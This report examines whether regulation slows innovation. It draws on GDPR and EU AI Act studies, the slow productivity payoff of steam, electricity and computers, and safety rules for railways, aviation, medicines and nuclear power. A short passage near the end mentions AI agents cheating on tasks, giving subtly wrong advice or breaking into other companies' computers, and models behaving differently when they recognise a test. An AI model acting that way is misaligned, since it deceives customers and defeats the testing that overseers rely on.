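Regulation can change what companies invent without reducing how much they invent. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Tomić and Dragičević report that research gives some support to the claim that such rules prompt innovation, but that economists still dispute whether firms end up better off. They also cite studies that found carbon pricing shifted patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technologies.

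Their own test used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For each of three EU measures, they compared patenting in the targeted field before and after the measure. They treat patents with applicants or inventors in several countries as higher in quality, and they repeated the comparison for those patents.

| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States | Rest of world | EU, international patents | US, international patents |
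|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green technology, after the European Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Core AI, after the AI Act proposal | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the measures did not suppress innovation, partly on the grounds that patenting never fell in absolute terms. This is weak evidence, because patenting in these fields was growing everywhere. European privacy patents grew at half the American rate, and in all three fields patenting grew more slowly in Europe than in the rest of the world. Europe's lead in international privacy patents may partly reflect cooperation between neighbours, since the filter counts a team from Germany, France and Belgium as international but not one from California, Texas and New York.

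Subsidies also complicate the comparison. The Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan and the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips, while GDPR had no comparable funding. The green and AI results therefore reflect both rules and public money. For GDPR alone, Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018. The EU's share of patents in privacy technology ended up 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix, but such a gap could easily arise by chance.

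*AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American export controls on advanced chips pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek built models that activate only part of their network for each piece of text and store what they have read in compressed form, and it came close to the best American models at much lower cost. DeepSeek might have pursued efficiency anyway, since it saves money. Even so, a limit on compute may slow a determined developer less than is implied by economic models that assume a fixed link between compute and progress.

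### Standards and adaptation

Common standards could widen a market by letting a company comply once and sell in many places. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that the AI Act would give firms a clearer path to compliance, and that other countries often end up following EU rules (the "Brussels effect"). It doesn't estimate how much trade or investment this would bring. The GDPR evidence gives the argument some indirect support, since uncertainty about what counted as compliance was one reason investors held back.

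Standards can arrive too late to help, though. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) consulted 20 people from government, industry, universities and civil society about AI in medicine. It found that the obligations were due to take effect before the support for meeting them was ready. The common technical standards were incomplete, and too few organisations could certify products. A hospital supplier in that position pays to comply with a rule without the certainty that a standard should bring. The timing of standards could affect adoption as much as how strict they are.

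Some effects also shrink as firms adapt. The fall in European venture deals was largest in the first six months after GDPR took effect, although part of it lasted through the next six. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies showing that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers after GDPR and then returned to them. Investors also adapted by finding European partners.

New rules can also cause less upheaval than predicted. When Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, many expected developers to start charging users instead of relying on advertising. Kesler, one of the economists behind the GDPR app study, found that four years later the policy had raised the likelihood of an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, compared with apps on Google's store, as PPC Land reports. Apple's policy is a private rule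 that developers must follow to stay in its store, but it restricted some of the same data that GDPR did.

### Early evidence on the EU AI Act

The AI Act has been applying in stages since February 2025, and the EU is already amending it, according to Fudan University. The available studies therefore mostly test whether companies reacted to the prospect of the law. Tomić and Dragičević measure its effect from its proposal in 2021 and have only one year of AI patent data after that. The EU's share of patents in AI was 3.8 points higher than that of a mix of similar countries, but when they ran the same comparison on other countries, more than half of the results were at least as favourable. This evidence is too weak to support their claim that the Act encouraged AI invention, and it gives no sign that the Act discouraged it.

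In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied health care, a heavily regulated sector. They compared approvals of medical devices that use AI, related patents, and funding for health startups before and after the Act was announced, over a six-year period. Most of the data showed no sustained, statistically significant change. Startups may have ignored a law that was still years away, and a study of this kind could miss a modest effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that merely announcing AI rules drives companies out of a sector.

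Investment totals are a poor way to test the Act's effects. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. Computing infrastructure took 65 percent of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28 percent in the EU's 27 members. A single data centre deal could hide a collapse in funding for hundreds of small companies, or create a false impression of a boom, so counting deals, as the GDPR studies did, is safer.

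### What these results imply for AI rules

The GDPR studies make it reasonable to expect that a costly and unclear AI rule would reduce the number of new products and deter foreign investors for at least a year. The size of the effect is harder to predict from them, because GDPR restricted data that many apps relied on for advertising income, while an AI rule might restrict something that few startups sell.

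The companies in the studies most resemble small AI companies that build products on other companies' models. Frontier developers raise money in a few enormous deals and can afford lawyers, so a fall in the number of startup deals is weak evidence of how a rule would affect them. The French threshold may be more relevant to them. Amodei's proposed tests would apply only above a certain amount of compute, which could give a developer just below that amount a reason to stay there. If AI developers behave like French firms, the compute threshold would discourage modest improvements more than large ones, because a much better model would be worth the cost of testing.

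Fewer startups would slow the transition only if no other company supplied what they would have sold. An established software company, for example, might add the same AI feature to a product that hospitals already use. Adoption would then continue at much the same pace, with more of the profit going to large firms. Janßen and colleagues found that nobody could tell in advance which apps would be useful. If the same is true of AI products, established companies are less likely to supply what the missing startups would have sold.

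These studies don't show how AI rules would change growth over decades. The data on GDPR stop in 2019, at most 19 months after it took effect. If the number of new companies falls for two years and then recovers, output would be lower than it otherwise would have been, but its long-run growth rate would not change. Long-run growth would slow only if the shortage of new companies persisted and the inventions lost as a result held back later ones.

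Andreessen's claim is about rules on who may practise medicine, teach or build, so GDPR is a poor test of it. American states could provide a better test, because each state licenses these activities itself and some have begun to pass their own AI laws. Researchers could compare how much hospitals use AI in states with strict and permissive rules. Laws aimed at AI developers would be harder to study this way. Most developers sell the same model nationwide, so one state's law could change the product everywhere, leaving no unaffected state for comparison.

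## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Firms have usually taken decades to get much out of a new general-purpose technology, even when they could adopt it without a safety regulator's approval, as they could with steam engines in British cotton mills, electric motors in American factories and computers in offices. Any estimate of how long a rule would delay the productivity gains from AI has to start from that pace.

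### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). By 1870, steam supplied nine tenths of the country's power, but mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, and farms used hardly any.

Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830. It added 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 points at its peak, between 1850 and 1870. The peak began about 80 years after Watt's patent.

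Much of that delay came from the high cost of power from early steam engines. In a Lancashire textile mill, steam power cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, so many mill owners had little reason to give up their water wheels. High-pressure engines and better boilers then brought the cost down to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

Railways raised productivity sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and between 1850 and 1870 railways supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution. Crafts's figures leave out wider gains, such as larger factories and cheaper foreign trade, but most of those probably came after 1850 too.

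### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Electricity was slow to raise productivity more because of factories than because of motors. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. David writes in *Computer and Dynamo* that generators in 1900 were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929.

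In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but the shafts, the belts and the way people worked stayed the same.

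In the 1890s, some factory owners installed shorter shafts, each with its own motor and group of machines. They could then put related machines together and switch off idle departments. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the coal savings lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The larger gains came when firms put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes overhead. Manufacturers who had adopted electric drive often reported 20 to 30 percent more output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker.

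Engineers therefore knew about the large gains about twenty years before most factories had electric drive. Separate motors cost more to install, because each had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. Designing a new factory around them was also easier than rebuilding an old one, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. One shoe factory in Maine kept its overhead shafts until 1962.

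Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year in the three decades before 1919 and, by Devine's figures, by about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. Manufacturing output rose 64 percent over that decade while total hours worked fell by 5 percent. Electric motors don't explain all of this growth, because assembly lines spread at the same time. Devine's account of how the motors raised productivity relies on engineers of the period, some of whom sold electrical equipment.

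### Computers and the productivity J-curve

*The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this history with the slow start of computing. The microprocessor dates from around 1970, but only about 10 percent of the world's businesses used computers in 1990. According to the figures Crafts uses, computing and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 between 1996 and 2001.

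| | Commercial start | Half of power or firms | Large productivity gain | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1769 | Soon after 1830 | From 1850 | 80 years |
| Electricity in American factories | 1882–83 | About 1920 | 1920s | 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | About 1970 | After 1990 | From 1996 | 25 years |

The middle column uses shares of power for steam and electricity because the historical data are in horsepower, not numbers of firms. The lags also depend on the starting date. Computing's lag was more than 40 years if measured from the first commercial mainframes in the early 1950s. The lags seem to be getting shorter, but three cases are too few to predict the next lag.

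Crafts doubts that computing was slow at all, and on this view people expected too much too soon. Computing's contribution before 1990 was already larger than steam's at its peak, even after subtracting roughly 0.2 points for the more generous way American statisticians measure improvements in computers.

Official statistics can also make the gains look later than they are. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that a new general-purpose technology requires investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as new procedures and training. Statisticians count the hours staff spend on this work but not the value of what they create, so measured productivity is too low at first. When the new procedures start to raise output, measured productivity grows too quickly, because the earlier investment is missing from the accounts.

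Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its work for a year, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm has gained a redesign that might be worth 10 units. The next year, all 100 employees work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, but the true increase is 15 percent if the redesign counts as output from the first year, and part of that increase is a return on the redesign.

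Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American productivity for this kind of investment in computer hardware and software. The adjusted level was 15.9 percent above the official one at the end of 2017. They infer the size of the missing investment from stock market values, so the estimate would be too high if investors had overvalued technology.

A J-curve could explain why most executives in the survey described earlier reported no effect of AI on productivity. But executives would give the same answers in the first few years of a technology that never raised productivity.

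### Will AI spread at the same pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls AI a "normal technology", meaning that people can control it and that it spreads through society gradually, however large its eventual effects. They argue that the last of the stages described earlier is slow because organisations, laws and customs have to adapt.

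About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all American working hours involved it. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

Some later observers agree with them. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, sees the usual pattern of enthusiasts showing what is possible while most people wait until a tool is clearly useful. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, thinks the change could take a century, partly because society resists change more than it did in earlier eras.

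Critics reply that AI has an advantage over steam and electricity because it reaches people through internet connections and devices they already own. A factory owner who wanted electricity in 1885 needed a generating station nearby. Heavy use of AI still requires new data centres, so this advantage is greatest for the first users.

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can also help with its own installation by writing software that connects it to a firm's records. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. Such coding help should shorten the technical part of reorganisation. Managers would still have to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and what to do with the staff whose work it takes over.

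The response also argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, are better comparisons than personal computers. But people could adopt these technologies without redesigning their employer's business. The response concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

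American businesses have adopted AI quickly in 2026. In the Census Bureau survey described earlier, the share using it rose by about 7 percentage points in just under 11 months, to almost a quarter. At that rate, half would use it by about the end of 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT.

Electricity's share of factory power is better compared with the share of work that involves AI than with the share of businesses that use AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 1.4 percent of work involved AI in mid-2026. By Devine's figures, electric motors provided about 0.3 percent of factory power in 1889 and just under 5 percent in 1899, so they probably passed 1.4 percent around 1895, some 12 years after their first use in a factory. AI reached that share less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, or six after 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to a large language model.

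By this rough measure, AI is spreading two to three times as fast as electricity did. Electric motors supplied 25 percent of factory power after 26 years. If AI followed the same curve at that faster pace, it would be involved in a quarter of all work between 2030 and 2033. Reaching that share in 2030 would put the economy between Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios. But many early motors only turned factories' existing shafts, and AI could likewise spread quickly while firms change little about how they work.

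The two sides disagree most about AI that improves itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread. It expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that self-improvement could break the historical pattern, but argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the economic effects of even a very capable system would come only after firms and institutions changed.

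### When a rule becomes the slowest step

Suppose a hospital needs five years to reorganise around an AI system and can do this while a regulator reviews the system. The whole process then takes as long as the longer of the two. A three-year review causes no delay, but a seven-year review delays the hospital by two years, and each further month of review adds another month.

If the hospital can't start until the review ends, the process takes *L* + *R*, so even a one-year review adds a full year. Regulators could shorten this delay by letting hospitals prepare during the review, for example by testing the system on old patient records.

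The loss also grows if AI makes reorganisation faster. If the hospital needed only one year to reorganise, the three-year review that previously caused no delay would hold it up by two years. People who expect AI to spread quickly therefore have more reason to worry about slow approvals, though they may also have more reason to want checks on it.

A rule can do more damage by preventing reorganisation than by delaying a purchase. Factories gained little from swapping steam engines for electric motors until they also changed their layout. A law that let firms buy AI but made them keep every old procedure would be like one that allowed electric motors but required factories to keep the overhead shafts that had carried power from the steam engine. Surveys would show high adoption while firms missed most of the benefit. Some old procedures protect people, as a doctor's second look at a scan might,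 and that protection may be worth the lost output.

The J-curve makes this kind of damage easy to miss. In the earlier example, a rule that prevented the redesign would have kept output at 100 in the first year, when the redesigning firm produced 90. Researchers who looked only at that year would conclude that the rule had raised productivity. Researchers studying AI rules should therefore measure whether firms have changed how they work, and follow them for several years.

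Delaying the first few users can also delay everyone who would have learned from them. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, explains their view that developers need feedback from real use to improve the technology. A rule that stopped a few hospitals from trying a system would barely affect this year's output, but it could delay the evidence other hospitals were waiting for.

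## What safety rules did to railways, aviation, medicines and nuclear power

American steamboat owners, railways, aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear utilities eventually had to meet federal safety rules, unlike the mill owners who installed steam engines and electric motors. The histories of these regulated industries help test whether rules delay a technology, change its direction, or help it spread by making people trust it.

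### Steamboat boilers

The first American federal safety rules were for steamboats. In 1838 Congress required owners to have boilers inspected twice a year, but the law gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a fee from the owners. A stricter law in 1852 created a federal inspection service for passenger boats. Every year, its inspectors tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes.

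Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, studied steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. They found no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile travelled were about 65 percent lower than the existing trend and other factors would predict. But the explosion rate had already fallen by 93 percent between 1825 and 1851.

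Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the law. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853, but only 42 percent below it by 1860. On these figures, the law sped up an improvement, part of which would have come anyway. Even this may overstate the law's effect, because just before 1852 many owners installed a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened.

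Passenger travel on these rivers grew by 37 percent between 1852 and 1860, so inspection didn't drive people away. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the rules did. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. Few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office summarised it in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies.

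### Brakes and couplers on the railways

In the 1880s, a worker joining two American freight cars usually had to stand between them and guide a metal link into place. Brakemen stopped a train by climbing along the roofs and turning a wheel on each car. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). Congress passed a law that year requiring automatic couplers on all cars used in interstate trade, and enough air-braked cars in each train for the driver to control its speed. The deadline was January 1898, later extended to August 1900.

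McDonald's figures give these rates for accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars:

| Per 1,000 trainmen | 1893 | 1897 | 1900 | 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 48.7 | 29.1 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Deaths | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

About half of the fall in injuries had happened by 1897, before the original deadline. Some companies had started fitting the equipment before the law passed, and others were preparing for it. A depression also reduced traffic in the mid-1890s, and the railways employed 11 percent fewer trainmen in 1894 than in 1893.

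A comparison with Britain supports the view that the new couplers saved lives. Between 1889 and 1901, the death rate from coupling fell by 55 percent among American trainmen and by 21 percent among British ones, according to figures in Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. But the death rate from all causes fell by only 14 percent in the United States, compared with 48 percent in Britain. The law reduced the dangers of coupling and braking, but American trainmen's death rate from other causes rose.

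The 1893 law may also have solved a problem that the railways found hard to solve individually. Almost all passenger trains had air brakes by about 1877, without any federal requirement, but in 1889 fewer than 8 percent of freight cars had them. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains that freight cars, unlike most passenger cars, constantly moved between companies. A railway that paid for brakes on its own cars gained little if the other cars in the train had none. Most companies equipped their freight trains only after the industry had found ways to agree on common technology. The law gave all of them the same deadline, but it let them choose the coupler design and asked their own association to propose a standard height.

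Railways had opposed regulation because of its cost, and many asked for more time to comply during the depression. There is little sign that the law slowed their growth for long, since the number of trainmen rose by 57 percent between 1893 and 1908. It is less clear that the equipment paid for itself. Aldrich writes that it raised productivity as well as safety, while Usselman cites research that found much smaller gains from air brakes than from steel rails.

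Later railway safety rules achieved less because they dealt with smaller risks. Aldrich gives more credit to liability. A 1908 law raised what a worker's death typically cost a railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and most states soon made employers compensate injured workers automatically. Large companies then set up safety departments and looked for hazards that no rule covered.

### Aircraft certification and crash investigation

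Amodei thinks AI regulation should be modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, because aircraft, like AI, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. American aviation regulation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Under the act, the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. Much of the industry had asked for such a law because crashes were frightening away passengers and investors.

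To certify a new aircraft design, a manufacturer must show that it meets published standards. The manufacturer can then build thousands of copies, checking each against the approved design. When an aircraft crashes, investigators publish the cause, and regulators can require changes to every aircraft of that type. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it failed from metal fatigue. The Comet's maker lost its lead, but its competitors learned how to build safer jets.

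Flying became common and safe under this system. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety* (2024), estimated that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training contributed to this improvement in safety, and regulation encouraged some of these. Cheaper tickets explain much of the growth in travel. The United States began removing its controls on fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules.

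Aviation is good evidence that strict safety rules can coexist with rapid growth. It is weaker evidence that the rules caused the growth, because every major country certifies aircraft, which leaves no unregulated airline industry for comparison. Certification can also fail. The FAA had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Amodei proposes that outsiders test AI systems, which is meant to avoid relying on companies to check their own products.

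### New medicines after 1962

Since 1938, American law had required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, but a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within a set time. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that drugs also worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and stopped drugs from being approved automatically when the time ran out. The old rules had kept thalidomide off the American market, although some doctors had received it for trials.

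Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, he used pre-1962 data to predict the number of new drugs from prescription sales and spending on doctors. The model predicted 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

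Peltzman used the American Medical Association's evaluations to check whether the missing new drugs were ones that didn't work, in which case losing them would do no harm. Of the new drugs it had assessed from 1960–62, 20 percent were of doubtful value or no better than something cheaper, compared with 10 percent of those from 1964–70. Patients wasted less money after the law, but they also gained less from good new drugs. He estimated that the waste was about a third of the benefit in both periods, and that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

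The paper leaves out drug safety, so its net cost doesn't count any injuries or deaths the law prevented. The estimate of 25 missing drugs a year is also open to doubt, because annual introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that drop to changes in demand, but it was fitted to only 15 years of data.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method attributes to the law everything his model can't explain. They suggest other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious. Scientific advances had also made safety tests more elaborate and expensive, and companies might have used those tests even without the law. By one estimate they cite, the cost of developing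 a new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972, and any of these changes could have contributed.

Introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain, France and Germany, according to a former head of the FDA, which suggests that part of the cause was international. But the fall was larger in the United States, which Peltzman reports introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That comparison is the best evidence that the American law had a large effect of its own, though it can't separate the law's effect from that of other American changes.

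The figures also provide a rough test of whether certification creates trust. If it made doctors trust new drugs more, each drug should have taken a larger share of the market after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues report that the 233 new drugs of 1957–61 took 20 percent of sales, while the 76 of 1967–71 took 5.5 percent. The average share per drug fell slightly, from about 0.09 to 0.07 percent. Doctors may already have trusted new drugs before 1962, or thalidomide may have offset any gain in trust.

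Hospitals had been cautious about new drugs even without a rule requiring it, so removing an approval rule wouldn't have eliminated their delay in adopting them. New drugs introduced in 1960–62 took 14 percent of sales outside hospitals within a year of launch, but only 5.6 percent of hospital sales. Their share of hospital sales took four years to reach 11.8 percent.

How fast an agency works can matter as much as what it requires. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) examines generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already judged effective. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each generic, but by 2015 the median approval took 42 months. In 2017 the agency began to give priority to drugs with few competitors. Approvals rose from 54 a month in the previous two years to 73 a month in the next two, and prescription prices, which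 had been rising faster than inflation, began to rise more slowly than inflation. Changes in public health insurance may explain some of the difference in prices.

Mulligan also points out that patients don't simply wait for approval. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people turned to remedies outside the agency's control that might have been useless or dangerous. This form of leakage makes a slow review less protective than it looks.

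### Nuclear power stations

In the 1970s, an American utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it. Between the two licences, regulators kept adding requirements for earthquakes, fires and emergency cooling, and could apply them to half-built plants. Builders then had to redesign and sometimes replace finished work while paying interest on their loans.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs per unit of capacity nearly tripled between American nuclear plants started in 1967 and those started in 1972, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania can't have started this trend, but it probably made it worse, because plants still under construction at the time ended up costing much more.

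Safety rules were only part of the reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced how the cost of each component changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants did as little as a thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry had expected.

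These causes are hard to separate completely. Time a crew spends waiting for an inspector appears in the data as low productivity, and an engineer's work redrawing a pipe to meet a new rule appears as an indirect cost. Poor management, such as starting construction before the design is complete, can also turn a modest rule into a long delay.

Other countries' experience suggests that regulation doesn't have to raise costs this much. Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics replied that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. If the figures are roughly right, a stable design and an experienced builder can offset much of the cost of safety rules.

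American electricity use also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors and often relied on coal instead. Coal pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so rules that made reactors safer but too expensive to build may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

### Britain's red-flag law

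Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for heavy traction engines, but it later applied to cars too. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, though someone still had to walk in front. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from that rule and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

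The red-flag law made early cars almost useless on British roads, but only for about ten years, because Karl Benz didn't patent his petrol car until 1886. France became the leading producer in the 1890s. Germany also fell behind France despite having no such law, so the law can't be the only reason Britain did. By 1913 British companies were making about 34,000 cars a year, more than Germany and about three quarters of France's output. The law probably delayed the British industry by several years without permanently lowering its growth.

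### What made rules costly or helpful

| | Were accidents visible? | Did users fear the product? | Were standards stable? | Were there substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats and railways | Yes | Some did | Mostly | Few at first |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Trains, ships and cars |
| Medicines | Often not | Less, until thalidomide | Decided case by case | Older drugs |
| Nuclear power | Rare but very visible | Many neighbours did | No | Coal and gas |
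| Early cars in Britain | Yes | Other road users did | Yes, but written for traction engines | Horses and trains |

When accidents are visible, customers can avoid dangerous products, so companies have their own reasons to accept a safety rule. McDonald describes how newspaper reports of train wrecks made some Americans refuse to travel by rail. Airlines had the same problem. Regulators can also learn from visible accidents. An ineffective drug is harder to notice because many patients recover anyway, so a company that tests thoroughly may get little reward for it.

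People feared both flying and nuclear power, so fear alone doesn't explain the results. Airline passengers benefit from the flight and can see that millions of others land safely, while people who live near a reactor bear a risk but get the same electricity as everyone else. Reassurance was therefore worth more to airlines than to utilities, whose customers could hardly tell where their power came from.

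Whether safety standards stayed stable probably mattered more than how strict they were, since a strict rule that stays the same can cost less to meet than a moderate one that keeps changing. Aircraft makers spread the cost of certifying a design over hundreds or thousands of planes, and railways had seven years to meet a requirement that Congress set in advance. American nuclear plants, by contrast, differed from one another and were built under rules that changed during construction.

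Substitutes make it easier to abandon a regulated technology. Utilities could burn coal instead of using nuclear power, but American shippers in 1893 often had no good alternative to the railway. Substitutes can also protect the public from a rule's downsides, but only if they are about as good and as safe as what they replace.

### Which features AI shares

Some AI failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, are as visible as a train wreck. Others are as hard to notice as a drug that doesn't work. A customer may never learn that an agent cheated on a task or gave subtly wrong advice, so better-aligned models may not sell better without outside testing. Developers can at least record what their agents do, which would give investigators something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

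An AI model resembles an aircraft design in that one test can cover millions of copies. But aircraft makers sell the same design for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. If every model had to wait three months for approval, the loss would be limited, because customers would always be about three months behind. If reviewers couldn't keep up, as happened with generic drugs, the delay would grow with each new model. The number of qualified testers could then matter more than how strict the test is.

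Standards for AI are far less settled than those for aircraft. Engineers know how to test a wing until it breaks, but some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Regulators will have to change their tests as they learn, which risks repeating the expensive rework that changing rules caused in nuclear power. They could avoid some of it by applying new requirements only to models that haven't begun training, although a serious new danger might require changes to existing models too.

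A restricted AI model is also easier to replace than a reactor. A company can switch to a foreign or open-weight model in an afternoon. Rules on one developer may therefore slow the use of AI less than the nuclear case suggests, and may prevent less harm.

Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. That approach works for AI only if its accidents are small enough to recover from. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI systems may eventually be less like aircraft than like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and that they might then need tougher rules than he proposes now.

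These cases don't give a rate of delay that could be applied to AI. They use different measures (new drugs a year, the cost of a power station, and injuries per worker), so an average would have no meaning. Other things also changed at about the same time as each rule, and only the steamboat and drug studies estimate what would have happened without it. Governments tend to regulate technologies that are already causing harm, so a slowdown after a new law may be partly due to the harm itself. For example, thalidomide's effect on doctors may have contributed to the slowdown in new drugs.

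These cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. People remember reactors for becoming so expensive and aircraft for becoming so safe, but few notice the hundreds of ordinary rules on lifts, gas pipes and electrical wiring. Choosing different technologies could make regulation look much more harmful or much more helpful.

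## What rules and safety tests have delayed since 2025

The best-documented delays to frontier AI since 2025 occurred when models failed their developers' own safety tests. Laws have delayed it less, because most of the new ones require documents and reports or have yet to take full effect. Local voters have also opposed data centres, and power and chips have been scarce, so it is hard to tell how much any one cause has slowed AI.

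### The controls in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the new laws. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. But the EU has postponed the Act's heaviest duties, which fall on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It moved the rules for a list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

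California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

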